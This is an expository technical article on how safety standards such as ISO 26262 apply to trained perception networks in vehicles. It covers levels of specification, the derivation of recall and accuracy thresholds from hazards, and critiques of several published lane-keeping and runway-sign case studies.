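# Levels of specification for machine-learning perception components, and which of them can satisfy safety standards

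## What safety standards expect of a specification, and where a trained model departs from it

A perception component is software that turns a machine's sensor data into statements about its surroundings, such as "a pedestrian is at the kerb" or "a stop sign is forty metres ahead". In cars with driver assistance or automated driving, engineers usually build this component by training a neural network on labelled examples. Safety standards were developed for software built differently, where engineers first write down what the program must do and then check the program against that specification. Trained components fit these standards badly because nobody has managed to write down in full what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian.

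Levels of specification are meant to keep part of the scheme. Engineers may be unable to specify the network's complete behaviour, but they can still state what the component must achieve on the road, how well the model must score, which constraints its outputs must never break and what the training data must contain. Each of these is a kind of specification, but whether it is suitable depends on what a safety standard uses a specification for.

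### Hazards, safety goals and integrity levels

The main safety standard for cars is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. It adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. It covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers following the standard begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A hazard is system behavior that could cause harm, such as the car leaving its lane unintentionally. For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement to prevent or mitigate it.

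In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out such an analysis for the US road safety agency NHTSA, using a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They listed 24 functions and examined how each could malfunction, then searched separately for control actions that become unsafe in particular contexts. Together the two searches identified five hazards: the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, it steers too much and drives the car out of its lane, it disengages unexpectedly, the handover between driver and system is muddled, or it interferes with other vehicle systems. The analysis led to five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements, plus 26 additional requirements.

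Becker and colleagues excluded sensor and algorithm failures that do not come from malfunctioning electronics, and gave perception failures and poor lighting as examples. A camera network that runs exactly as built and still misses the lane marking at dusk therefore falls outside their analysis. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses harm of that kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". But Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, pointed out that the draft of that standard dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, and set no requirements for software development like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. That is why the argument about specification has mostly been an argument about ISO 26262. (A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, complements both standards for AI components, as *The Necessity of a Holistic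 Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains; according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), conventional pre-processing code inside an AI system stays under ISO 26262.)

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how probable it is that the vehicle is exposed to the hazardous situation, how far the driver could still control it, and how severe the outcome could be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). The grade is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Hazards below A are labelled QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. A safety goal has the same ASIL as its hazard, and every requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits it.

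The ASIL determines how rigorous the development has to be. Part 6 of the standard lists software methods, 83 by Salay and Czarnecki's count, and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL. Graceful degradation, giving up less important functions after an error to protect the important ones, is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy has no recommendation at A and B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D.

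As Salay and Czarnecki explain, these tables are based on the principle that developers who work with adequate rigour reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The principle relies on the developers' methods rather than on a measured error rate, and most of those methods need something to check the software against.

### The V-shaped process

Several layers of description lie between a safety goal and running code. Functional safety requirements state what must happen to achieve the goal. Technical safety requirements state how hardware and software will do this, and software safety requirements cover the software's part. The architecture, the individual units and the code follow. Engineers draw this sequence as the left arm of a V, running down from goals to code. The right arm runs back up through unit tests and integration tests to the validation of the whole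 vehicle against its safety goals.

Each layer on the left is the specification for the layer beneath it and supplies the acceptance criteria for the test on the opposite arm. At each step down, someone verifies by review, simulation, proof or test that the lower layer refines the upper one. A refinement may add detail, but it may not add new behaviour or contradict behaviour the upper layer has settled.

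*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) uses emergency braking to illustrate how engineers refine a safety goal. The goal is to prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake. Engineers cannot test for "unintended", so they refine the goal: the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. They then have to define "obstacle" as an object with a certain trajectory, and "object" needs a definition too.

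Every such translation relies on a model of the world, which can be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a German court case about an airbag whose designers had equated an accident with a certain acceleration in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. The specification was complete, and no implementation error caused the accident. A complete specification therefore does not guarantee safety, but it lets an engineer verify every step below it and find the faulty assumption afterwards.

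The developers collect all this in a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains the hazards, the safety goals, the steps that refine those goals into software, and the results of verification and testing. The argument depends on traceability, which means that an assessor can follow recorded, justified links from a piece of the implementation up to the hazard it helps to control, or from the hazard down to the implementation.

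### How a perception model learns

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised learning, the usual form of training. The developers start with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a camera image, and each y is its label. For images, a human annotator typically assigns the label. The developers assume that an unknown function f generated the labels, so that y = f(x), and look for a function h that approximates f.

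For a camera, x is a list of numbers: one high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million values, so systems usually shrink or segment the image first. The function h is a neural network, in which layers of simple computing units pass numbers to one another. Its behaviour depends on adjustable parameters, and Borg and colleagues note that a large network can have hundreds of millions of them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. For an object detector, each label is a box around the object and a class, such as "stop sign".

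Success on the training images is not the aim. The network has to generalise, which means giving good answers on images it has never processed. To find out whether it does, developers divide their data:

- The training set serves to fit the parameters.
- The validation set stays out of the fitting and helps developers choose between settings, such as the number of layers or the size of the training steps.
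- The test set plays no part in either, and gives an estimate of performance on new data.

Paterson and colleagues also separate internal test data from verification data. The development team tests its candidate models on the internal test data. A model is tested on the verification data only once the team considers it fit for release, and that data must be collected and managed independently of development. Safety engineers may be misled by the term "validation", which in machine learning means tuning on held-back data. In ISO 26262, safety validation is the confirmation, at vehicle level, that the safety goals are adequate and achieved.

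### The assumption of a full specification

Spanfelner and colleagues describe a system, at any layer, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, f: I → O. Verification is possible only for inputs whose output the description defines, so the description has to be complete at some point in development. Salay and Czarnecki later defined a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each legal input, and a partial specification as one that allows one or more. The left arm of the V model requires a complete specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) credit Spanfelner and colleagues with identifying this assumption, and add that the same assumption underlies aerospace practice.

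The assumption was reasonable for older driver assistance. Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control rest on physical models of the vehicle, which Spanfelner and colleagues judge complete enough for engineers to derive complete technical specifications from them. Object recognition has no such model. Developers instead have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving video with a classification for each situation. These cover a very small part of what can happen on a road, and nobody has specified anything for the rest.

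This leaves a gap halfway down the left arm, between the safety goals above, which concern braking and pedestrians, and the requirements below, which describe a general-purpose learning program. Those lower requirements would be much the same if the program were meant to recognise something else. The usual tests of the code still work, but they show only that the learning algorithm runs correctly and, as Spanfelner and colleagues put it, that "neurons behave like neurons". The software becomes specific to its task only through training, and it can then be checked only against the examples.

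Salay and colleagues give sound reasons for rejecting the idea that a training set is itself the specification, even though it pairs inputs with correct outputs.

A specification is valuable for safety because a single sentence of it can govern infinitely many cases, whereas a training set is finite and specifies nothing about images outside it. A thousand hours of video at 30 frames per second contains 108 million frames, but the number of possible high-definition frames, at 256 levels per colour value, has about fifteen million digits. Nearly all of those possible frames would be meaningless noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones.

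The set may also be unrepresentative of what the car will encounter. Even a representative set can contain too few dangerous situations, because they are often rare. Salay and Czarnecki also mention that the camera may sit at a different angle on the test vehicle than on the production car, and that a city's appearance may slowly change after data collection.

The training algorithm pushes the outputs towards the labels, so the finished model is "correct by construction" on its training set, up to the limits of the model type and the algorithm. Because training is designed to produce this agreement, counting it as verification would mean counting the same evidence twice. Spanfelner and colleagues give an example of how little such agreement can mean. Their sample points lie close to a straight line, and an optimiser finds a line that fits them well, but the true relation is a sine wave, which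 no straight line can follow beyond the samples.

A separate test set is better evidence, since the model has not learned from it. It gives an estimate of the error rate, with a statistical guarantee at best, and the rate in operation may differ. An error rate is hard to reconcile with how ISO 26262 treats software. The standard accepts a very low failure rate in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random hardware failures. For software, a trained model will usually fail on some of the test set, and Salay and Czarnecki read the clause on unit testing to mean that every such failure is serious, at all ASILs, and calls for careful assessment.

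Spanfelner and colleagues proposed extending the hardware treatment. Developers would identify the conditions that degrade recognition, test combinations of them, estimate how often the whole system would violate a safety goal, and compare that estimate with an accepted rate. Something like this is hard to avoid for any component that errs, but it leaves the gap in the left arm unfilled and moves the burden of proof to validation at the end.

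### How many of the standard's methods survive

In 2017, Salay and colleagues assessed whether the 34 unit-level software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262 still work for a trained component. About 40 per cent did not apply at all. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. Many of the others carried over unchanged because they treat the unit as a black box.

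The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki separates two obstacles. One is the lack of a specification. The other is non-interpretability: a person who inspects the parameters of a neural network cannot read off what it does or why. For each obstacle on its own, they calculated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods remains applicable, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. For one ASIL, a, the score is

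S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose there were three methods, one highly recommended and two recommended, and only the first survived. The score would be 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50, although two of the three methods had gone. The published figures are averages over the four ASILs.

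| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the implementation is interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but the implementation is not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testers need to know the right answer but seldom need to look inside the unit, so about half of the testing methods are unusable without a specification, but almost none are lost when the implementation is opaque. Verification includes walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read the implementation, so it loses three quarters of its weight when they can't understand it. The scores barely vary between ASILs; the largest standard deviation is 0.03.

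A deep network that recognises pedestrians faces both obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but a method that fails under one obstacle also fails under both, so the joint scores cannot exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These numbers are best taken as a rough measure. The weights reflect how strongly the 2011 edition recommends a method, which may have little to do with how many faults the method finds, and only two researchers judged the methods. Borg and colleagues also concluded, after a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Source code review and exhaustive coverage testing were among the techniques they found do not carry over.

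### The levels of specification

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network's complete input-output behaviour is not the only candidate for a specification. Developers, they wrote, specify and implement a trained component at several levels, "some of which may satisfy the assumption in the standard". At the top is a requirement such as "identify pedestrians", meaning those the vehicle should avoid harming. This requirement is abstract, but engineers can state it completely and trace it to hazards. Further down, they can carefully specify what the training, validation and test sets must contain, then verify the collected data against that specification. Completeness of the data remains a problem, and Salay and colleagues suggest using coverage as a surrogate for it, as software testers already do when they design test sets.

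"Completeness" means less here than it does in the V-model. "Identify pedestrians" may cover everything the component is responsible for, but it does not fix one right output for every image, and it does not determine whether a figure in a shop window is a person or a mannequin. The data requirements do not follow from it as one refinement follows from another, since a network can learn from data that meet every requirement and still miss people. The 2017 claim is therefore modest, and its "may" is justified. Some levels can be fully stated, checked and traced, but the links between them need separate arguments.

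Later work added to the list. In 2017 Salay and colleagues had only recommended partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. A year later Salay and Czarnecki rewrote the standard's clause on software safety requirements to require both the strongest partial behavioural specification that developers can define and a specification of the data set. AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues' method for building safety cases, adds a level between the requirement on the component and the requirements on the data, where the safety requirement is restated in quantities that developers can measure on a model's outputs. These additions bring the total to six levels, from the hazard downwards.

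| Level | Example | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Component safety requirement: what the component must do in the outside world to keep a hazard controlled | Detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it | Salay and colleagues, as "high-level requirements" |
| Model requirement: the same demand as a score on the model's outputs | Mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, of at least 0.90 | Paterson and colleagues |
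| Partial behavioural specification: a constraint on every input-output pair that does not fix every output | Snow added to an image does not change the class of an object in it | Salay and colleagues as a recommendation; Salay and Czarnecki as a formal requirement |
| Data requirements: what the data must contain and how annotators must label them | Samples for each viable combination of the listed rain, fog and lighting conditions | Salay and colleagues |
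| Verified dataset: the gathered data after a check against the data requirements | Images from Germany, after removal of signs that UK roads do not have | Salay and colleagues |
| Trained model: the network with its final parameters | The stop-sign detector that goes into the car | Salay and colleagues, as the implementation |

The levels run from hazard to model, but they do not form a single chain, because the partial behavioural specification and the data requirements sit side by side under the model requirement. Constraints apply to all inputs, including those that no dataset contains. Where the constraints leave the output open, the data determine what the network learns. The verified dataset is both a product that an assessor can check against written requirements and a description of the wanted behaviour for the training algorithm. The dataset is the only such description, apart from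 any constraints that the developers build into the training.

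## Deriving a measurable requirement from a hazard

A hazard concerns a car and the road around it, but developers training a network need a target score on a set of images. The component safety requirement and the model requirement connect the two, and an assessor must be able to follow the argument from the hazard to the score. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a car keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. The paper includes enough numbers for a reader to redo the derivation, some of which is flawed.

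### From the lane to metres and frames

The hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally, which is also a hazard in the lane-centring analysis for NHTSA. The example car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers the car.

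The system requirement is that the car's outline stays within the safe drivable area under all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is one failure in 100 million hours, far too rare for test driving to confirm. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive two requirements on perception from it:

- The car's estimated offset from the lane centre may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. The allowed probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
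- When the tracker has no current markings and extrapolates from earlier ones, it may do so for at most 0.94 seconds.

A centred car has 0.95 m of lane on either side, so an error of 0.66 m towards one side leaves 0.29 m on that side. Shahbeigi and colleagues take the 0.66 m from a calculation of the safe area, but leave the full derivations to later work. Their component requirements match 94 frames to 0.94 seconds, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 m.

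A limit on consecutive errors is easier to defend when an assessor can see how it was derived. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and a physics-based calculation shows that five more lead to a crash. An assessor can recompute both numbers from the tracker's settings, the speed and the braking distance. The 143 frames need the same kind of calculation.

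### Component requirements and model requirements

In the lane-centring case, the network is the whole component. Its component requirements are still expressed in metres and frames, while its model requirements are expressed as scores.

| Level | Requirements in the lane-centring case |
|---|---|
| System | Stay in the safe area; failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Offset error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames; extrapolation for no more than 0.94 s |
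| Component | A limit on position error for the left and right markings; a limit on false markings, with a 30 cm length threshold to exclude debris and scraps of paint; reliable detection of safety-critical markings; fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right. Recall is the share of real markings it finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real. These scores don't account for time or distance. A recall of 0.910 means the model misses up to 9% of markings, but the misses could be scattered over an hour or concentrated in one long stretch of road. The component requirement permits scattered misses but forbids the long stretch, so deriving a model requirement always involves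 an assumption about how errors cluster.

### A sentence template with room for failure

Engineers often write requirements to a fixed pattern, with the same parts in the same order. One widely used pattern is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. In an EARS example from Shahbeigi and colleagues, the detector must pass the positions it detects to the tracker whenever the markings are visible.

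A useless detector could satisfy this requirement by outputting whatever positions it had detected, right or wrong. The requirement sets no tolerance, no limit on how long an error may last and no acceptable failure rate. It also does not define what "visible" means in rain or low sun. A trained network has no full lower-level specification to fill these gaps, so the requirement itself must state the missing quantities.

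Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a template with more fields. Here the example column uses the numbers from the perception requirement.

| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Dry motorway in sunlight |
| Condition | The situation that triggers it | Lane markings are present |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | Error in lateral position |
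| Relation | How the metric must compare with the threshold | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The threshold | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The frames over which the metric counts | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often a violation is tolerable | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be, given the uncertainty in the other fields | Left to later work |

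The empty last field is a gap because a failure probability estimated from a few thousand images is uncertain. Without a confidence level in the requirement, a tester cannot tell when the evidence is sufficient.

The template extends one from FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into formal logic. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe FRET as designed for deterministic components, but that is out of date. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a probability field and tried the extended tool on a collection of 334 requirements. In their notation, the lane limit could read:

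`in highway mode whenever offset_error > 0.66 the lane_detector shall with probability > 0.99 within 143 ticks satisfy offset_error <= 0.66`

Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after "shall", so that it applies only to the response. They also considered putting it at the front of the sentence, where it would cover the condition as well. With that placement, a requirement whose condition rarely occurs could hold with high probability even if the response failed every time. In the lane example, the probability applies each time the error exceeds the limit, and the 0.99 is a placeholder. To get a rate per hour, engineers would still have to estimate how often the error exceeds the limit in an hour of driving.

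A formal notation removes ambiguity from a single requirement, but it does not justify deriving the next requirement from it. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) points out that FRET users can arrange requirements as parents and children, but that this only organises them and creates no logical link between them.

### Redoing the calculation

The accuracy threshold starts from a model of how errors persist. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that one wrong frame makes the next more likely to be wrong, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and that the probability of failure over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the error rate per frame, p, must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They do not print the equation, but this one reproduces their figure:

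p × (1.05 p) × (1.05² p) × … × (1.05¹⁴² p) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor is meant to be the probability that a frame is wrong, given that all earlier frames were wrong. Collecting the terms gives p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.027.

The trouble is that a probability cannot exceed 1. With p = 0.027, the factors pass 1 after about 74 steps, and the last one is about 28. If each factor is capped at 1, the bound on p rises to about 0.24. Other assumptions about clustering move it much further:

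| Assumption about successive frames | Highest tolerable error rate per frame | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Errors become 5% likelier per frame, capped at certainty | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| The same growth without the cap, as published | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| One error always lasts for the whole 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

All four rows have the same safety target and the same 143 frames, so the differences in required accuracy come from the assumption about clustering. Shahbeigi and colleagues give no data for their growth factor of 1.05. The uncapped formula is stricter than the capped one, so the mistake is conservative, but only relative to a growth factor that nobody has measured.

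A detector's misses in successive frames are far from independent. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors on public driving recordings. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the recording car's lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at ten annotated frames per second. That detector's recall for cars was 0.56. If its misses had been independent, the chance of 160 in a row would have been about 10⁻⁵⁷.

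The lane-centring case nevertheless assumes that frames are independent when it converts the limit of 94 consecutive frames without a detection into a maximum share of 0.798, the solution of p⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Independence is least plausible here because worn paint and low sun last for many frames. The share includes frames where the network correctly reports nothing, since those also give the tracker no marking to use. The uncapped growth formula would have given a maximum share of 0.083.

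The target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ has no stated time unit, and its relation to the perception budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is unexplained. An hour at 100 frames per second contains about 2,500 successive stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch is allowed to fail with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of failures is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about 320 times the budget.

The accuracy threshold of 0.889 is also redundant, because any model that meets the thresholds for recall (0.910) and precision (0.995) will meet it. A model that exactly meets those two thresholds and finds 1,000 real markings misses 99 others and reports 5 false ones. Its accuracy is then at least 1,000 / 1,104, or 0.906, and any correct non-detections raise it further.

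Those 104 errors must also fit within the budget of 0.027, which requires at least 3,849 cases in all, so correctly detected markings can make up no more than 26% of the total. On a motorway, where nearly every frame shows a marking, the share would normally be much higher, and a model could meet the recall and precision requirements with more than three times the permitted error rate.

### Whether 0.889 is still traceable

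The derived accuracy was 0.973, but the requirement is 0.889. This raises the tolerable error rate about fourfold, from 2.7% to 11.1%. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they reached this practical lower bound by balancing the derived figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results".

The tracker can justify a looser requirement on the network because it bridges short gaps, so the vehicle can tolerate more errors from the network than the tracker passes on. But safety then depends partly on the tracker, so engineers would have to state how much it reduces the error rate, give it a requirement of its own and verify it. The case study has no figure for this reduction. Validation results are a poor reason to loosen the requirement, because a threshold chosen to suit what a model already achieves does not test that model.

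With the cap in place, an accuracy of 0.889 would meet the target under the growth model, which requires only 0.76. This result depends on the factor of 1.05. If errors became 13% more likely per frame instead of 5%, an accuracy of 0.889 would miss the target.

The case study also requires developers to eliminate systematic failures, which it defines as failures that specific inputs or gaps in the data trigger every time. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, developers must repeat the safety process. A network that no longer learns gives the same output for the same input, so every error on a stored validation image is reproducible. Read literally, the rule allows no validation errors, while the accuracy threshold allows an 11% error rate. A workable rule would need to distinguish recurring patterns of failure from errors on isolated images.

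Traceability requires links that are both recorded and justified. Shahbeigi and colleagues record their links well, in a table that connects each requirement to its parent and to a numbered justification. But the justification for the 0.889 figure is one sentence about balancing, which an assessor cannot check.

### A derivation for runway signs

An aviation example shows what a checkable link looks like, although it also depends on an assumption about clustering. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. He derives the model requirement as follows:

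1. The hazard assessment classifies a faulty alert as minor, because the pilots are still looking out for signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows such a failure with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming two signs and four hours per flight, the target becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. This is the component requirement.
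3. The component decides on the basis of 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
4. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.
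5. That sum reaches the target at p = 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin.
6. The model requirement is a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

The 12 images also have a physical basis. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and must detect the sign from no more than 85 m away. It travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for the images.

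Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent. If the network either finds a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 means that the component misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target. He replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences.

This defence works only if the engineers test the component requirement. A network with clustered misses could reach a recall of 0.9 and still fail to warn the pilots, and measuring recall alone would not reveal the failure. The model requirement is a useful target for developers, but it cannot replace the requirement it came from. Pai also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and accepts that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

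### Why equal errors are not equally dangerous

Recall gives every missed object the same weight. Kaul and colleagues contrast a parked car 50 m away in the next lane with a car 10 m straight ahead, and propose measuring how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a stationary object in its path, the necessary deceleration is

a = v² / (2 (R − v t))

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s, an object 50 m ahead requires 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. An object 10 m ahead requires 7.1 m/s², which they class as emergency braking. A recall score counts each as one miss.

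In tests by Kaul and colleagues, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because their filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measure for finding cases to examine, but say it is unsuitable for certification.

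The ranking of detectors also changes. One detector produced more false car tracks than another (40,172 against 36,239), but its false tracks were shorter-lived and would have caused a third less unnecessary braking in total, which precision alone would not have shown.

In the lane-centring case, Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish false markings outside the real one from those inside it, which are closer to the car and more dangerous. They recommend that such differences guide the thresholds, but their precision requirement of 0.995 counts both kinds equally. One remedy is to write separate requirements for the dangerous zone, such as the area within a stated distance of the car. The stop-sign requirement in the earlier table does this by counting only frames taken within 80 metres.

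### Splitting the operational design domain

The danger of an error and the difficulty of detection also vary with the surroundings. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) note that a missed speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. A single score for the whole ODD hides such differences. Suppose 90% of the test images are sunny, with a recall of 0.95, and 10% are rainy, with a recall of 0.60. The overall recall is 0.915, so the model passes the lane-centring threshold of 0.910 even though it misses 40% of markings in the rain.

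The case study therefore divides the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), subsets that each describe a specific operating situation. The first, POD0, might be a motorway in sunshine. Engineers then vary one attribute at a time, for example replacing sunshine with rain in POD1, and merge the results until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that could affect the network. Each set of model requirements specifies the PODs in which it must hold. The case study considers a model robust if it meets its requirements in every POD, whereas AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately.

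*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the division systematic for degraded cameras. It sorts camera problems into five types and gives each problem a few discrete states. A lens scratch, for example, can be negligible, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Problems that arise in use, such as scratches, dirt and a displaced camera, have 108 possible combinations once the impossible ones are removed. The other four types have 72, 36, 12 and 24. Taken separately, the five types yield 252 situations. Combined, they would yield about 80 million, before adding any weather, road or traffic conditions. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical PODs to future work.

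The scheme stays manageable only if engineers leave out attributes that do not matter, and leaving one out amounts to claiming that it does not affect safety. The lane-centring case suggests that ambient temperature could be excluded, but the camera study lists extreme temperature among the conditions that can degrade the image. Engineers are supposed to record every attribute they exclude, and they should also record why. The lane-centring case has thresholds only for POD0. A requirement for rain needs its own derivation, because errors may occur at a different rate and cluster differently in rain.

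### How a broken link shows itself

Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical methods for tracing requirements through a trained component. Some authors link requirements in a matrix without explaining why one follows from another. The survey recommends "satisfaction arguments", which are written explanations of how meeting the lower-level requirements ensures that the higher-level one is met. A satisfaction argument for the value 0.889 would have to include the missing figure for the tracker.

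The car industry has a similar expectation. In *DL-SPICE*, a guideline from a joint research body of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, Li, Ramesh S and Upadhyay (2023) write that performance indicators should be traceable to the requirements of the AI function and of the system that uses it, and that developers should detail how they derived the target thresholds. Under the guideline, the carmaker provides the requirements and the context of the feature, and the supplier provides the evidence about the model. Deriving a recall target from a requirement in metres therefore often involves both companies, because it depends on the carmaker's knowledge of what performance is needed to address the hazard and the supplier's knowledge of how the network's errors cluster.

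A misleading average is harder to spot than a threshold without a derivation, because the number may look as if it came straight from the safety requirement. The lane-centring case limits the mean squared error of detected markings to "0.66 m", apparently carried over from the perception requirement. Squared error is measured in square metres, and a value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which already exceeds the 0.66 m limit. The averaging is a more serious problem than the units because it can hide a long run of large errors. If a model misplaced both markings by a metre for 144 consecutive frames and located them perfectly in the other 856 frames of a thousand, it would break the perception requirement that the score is meant to support, but its score of 0.144 m² would pass easily.

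*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes combining detection quality, object relevance and detection time into one score, so that engineers can compare systems easily. This score is useful for choosing between detectors, but an assessor reviewing a safety case also needs the separate values, because high detection quality could offset a dangerously late detection in the combined score.

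Links that were sound at first can break later. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists from the automotive perception industry and research institutes. It describes accuracy thresholds and prediction horizons that lag behind the software, and sensor upgrades that are recorded in some documents but not others. The interviews do not show how common such failures are, but the lane-centring requirement shows how easily one could happen. It allows an error to last up to 143 frames. If the carmaker switched to a camera that runs at 30 frames per second without updating the requirement, the permitted error would last 4.8 seconds instead of 1.43, and the car would travel about 148 m in that time.

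## Writing down the part of the behaviour that can be specified

A required recall of 0.9 limits how often a network may miss a pedestrian, but it does not define what counts as a pedestrian in any particular image. Partial behavioural specifications do so for some images. Before writing any, engineers should find out whether the safety function needs a trained model. If they can specify the function completely, they can program it and verify it in the ordinary way.

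### Whether the function has to be learned

Salay and Czarnecki propose a requirement, MLIN1, under which developers start software development by assessing whether a safety requirement needs a trained component or whether a programmed one would be acceptable. If a programmed one is acceptable, they must use it.

In their example, the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs training because "pedestrian" has no complete definition. Engineers can, however, state "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and implement it with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and conventional signal processing. "Obstacle" still needs a definition, but a physical one is enough, such as anything that rises more than 15 cm above the road and reflects the laser. That definition includes a drifting plastic bag and leaves out a pothole, but engineers can apply it to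 every case.

When one component must detect both obstacles and pedestrians, developers can split it and program the obstacle part. They can also replace the pedestrian requirement with a stronger one that can be specified, which is to detect all obstacles. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a system that meets this requirement also detects all pedestrians, which is enough for collision avoidance.

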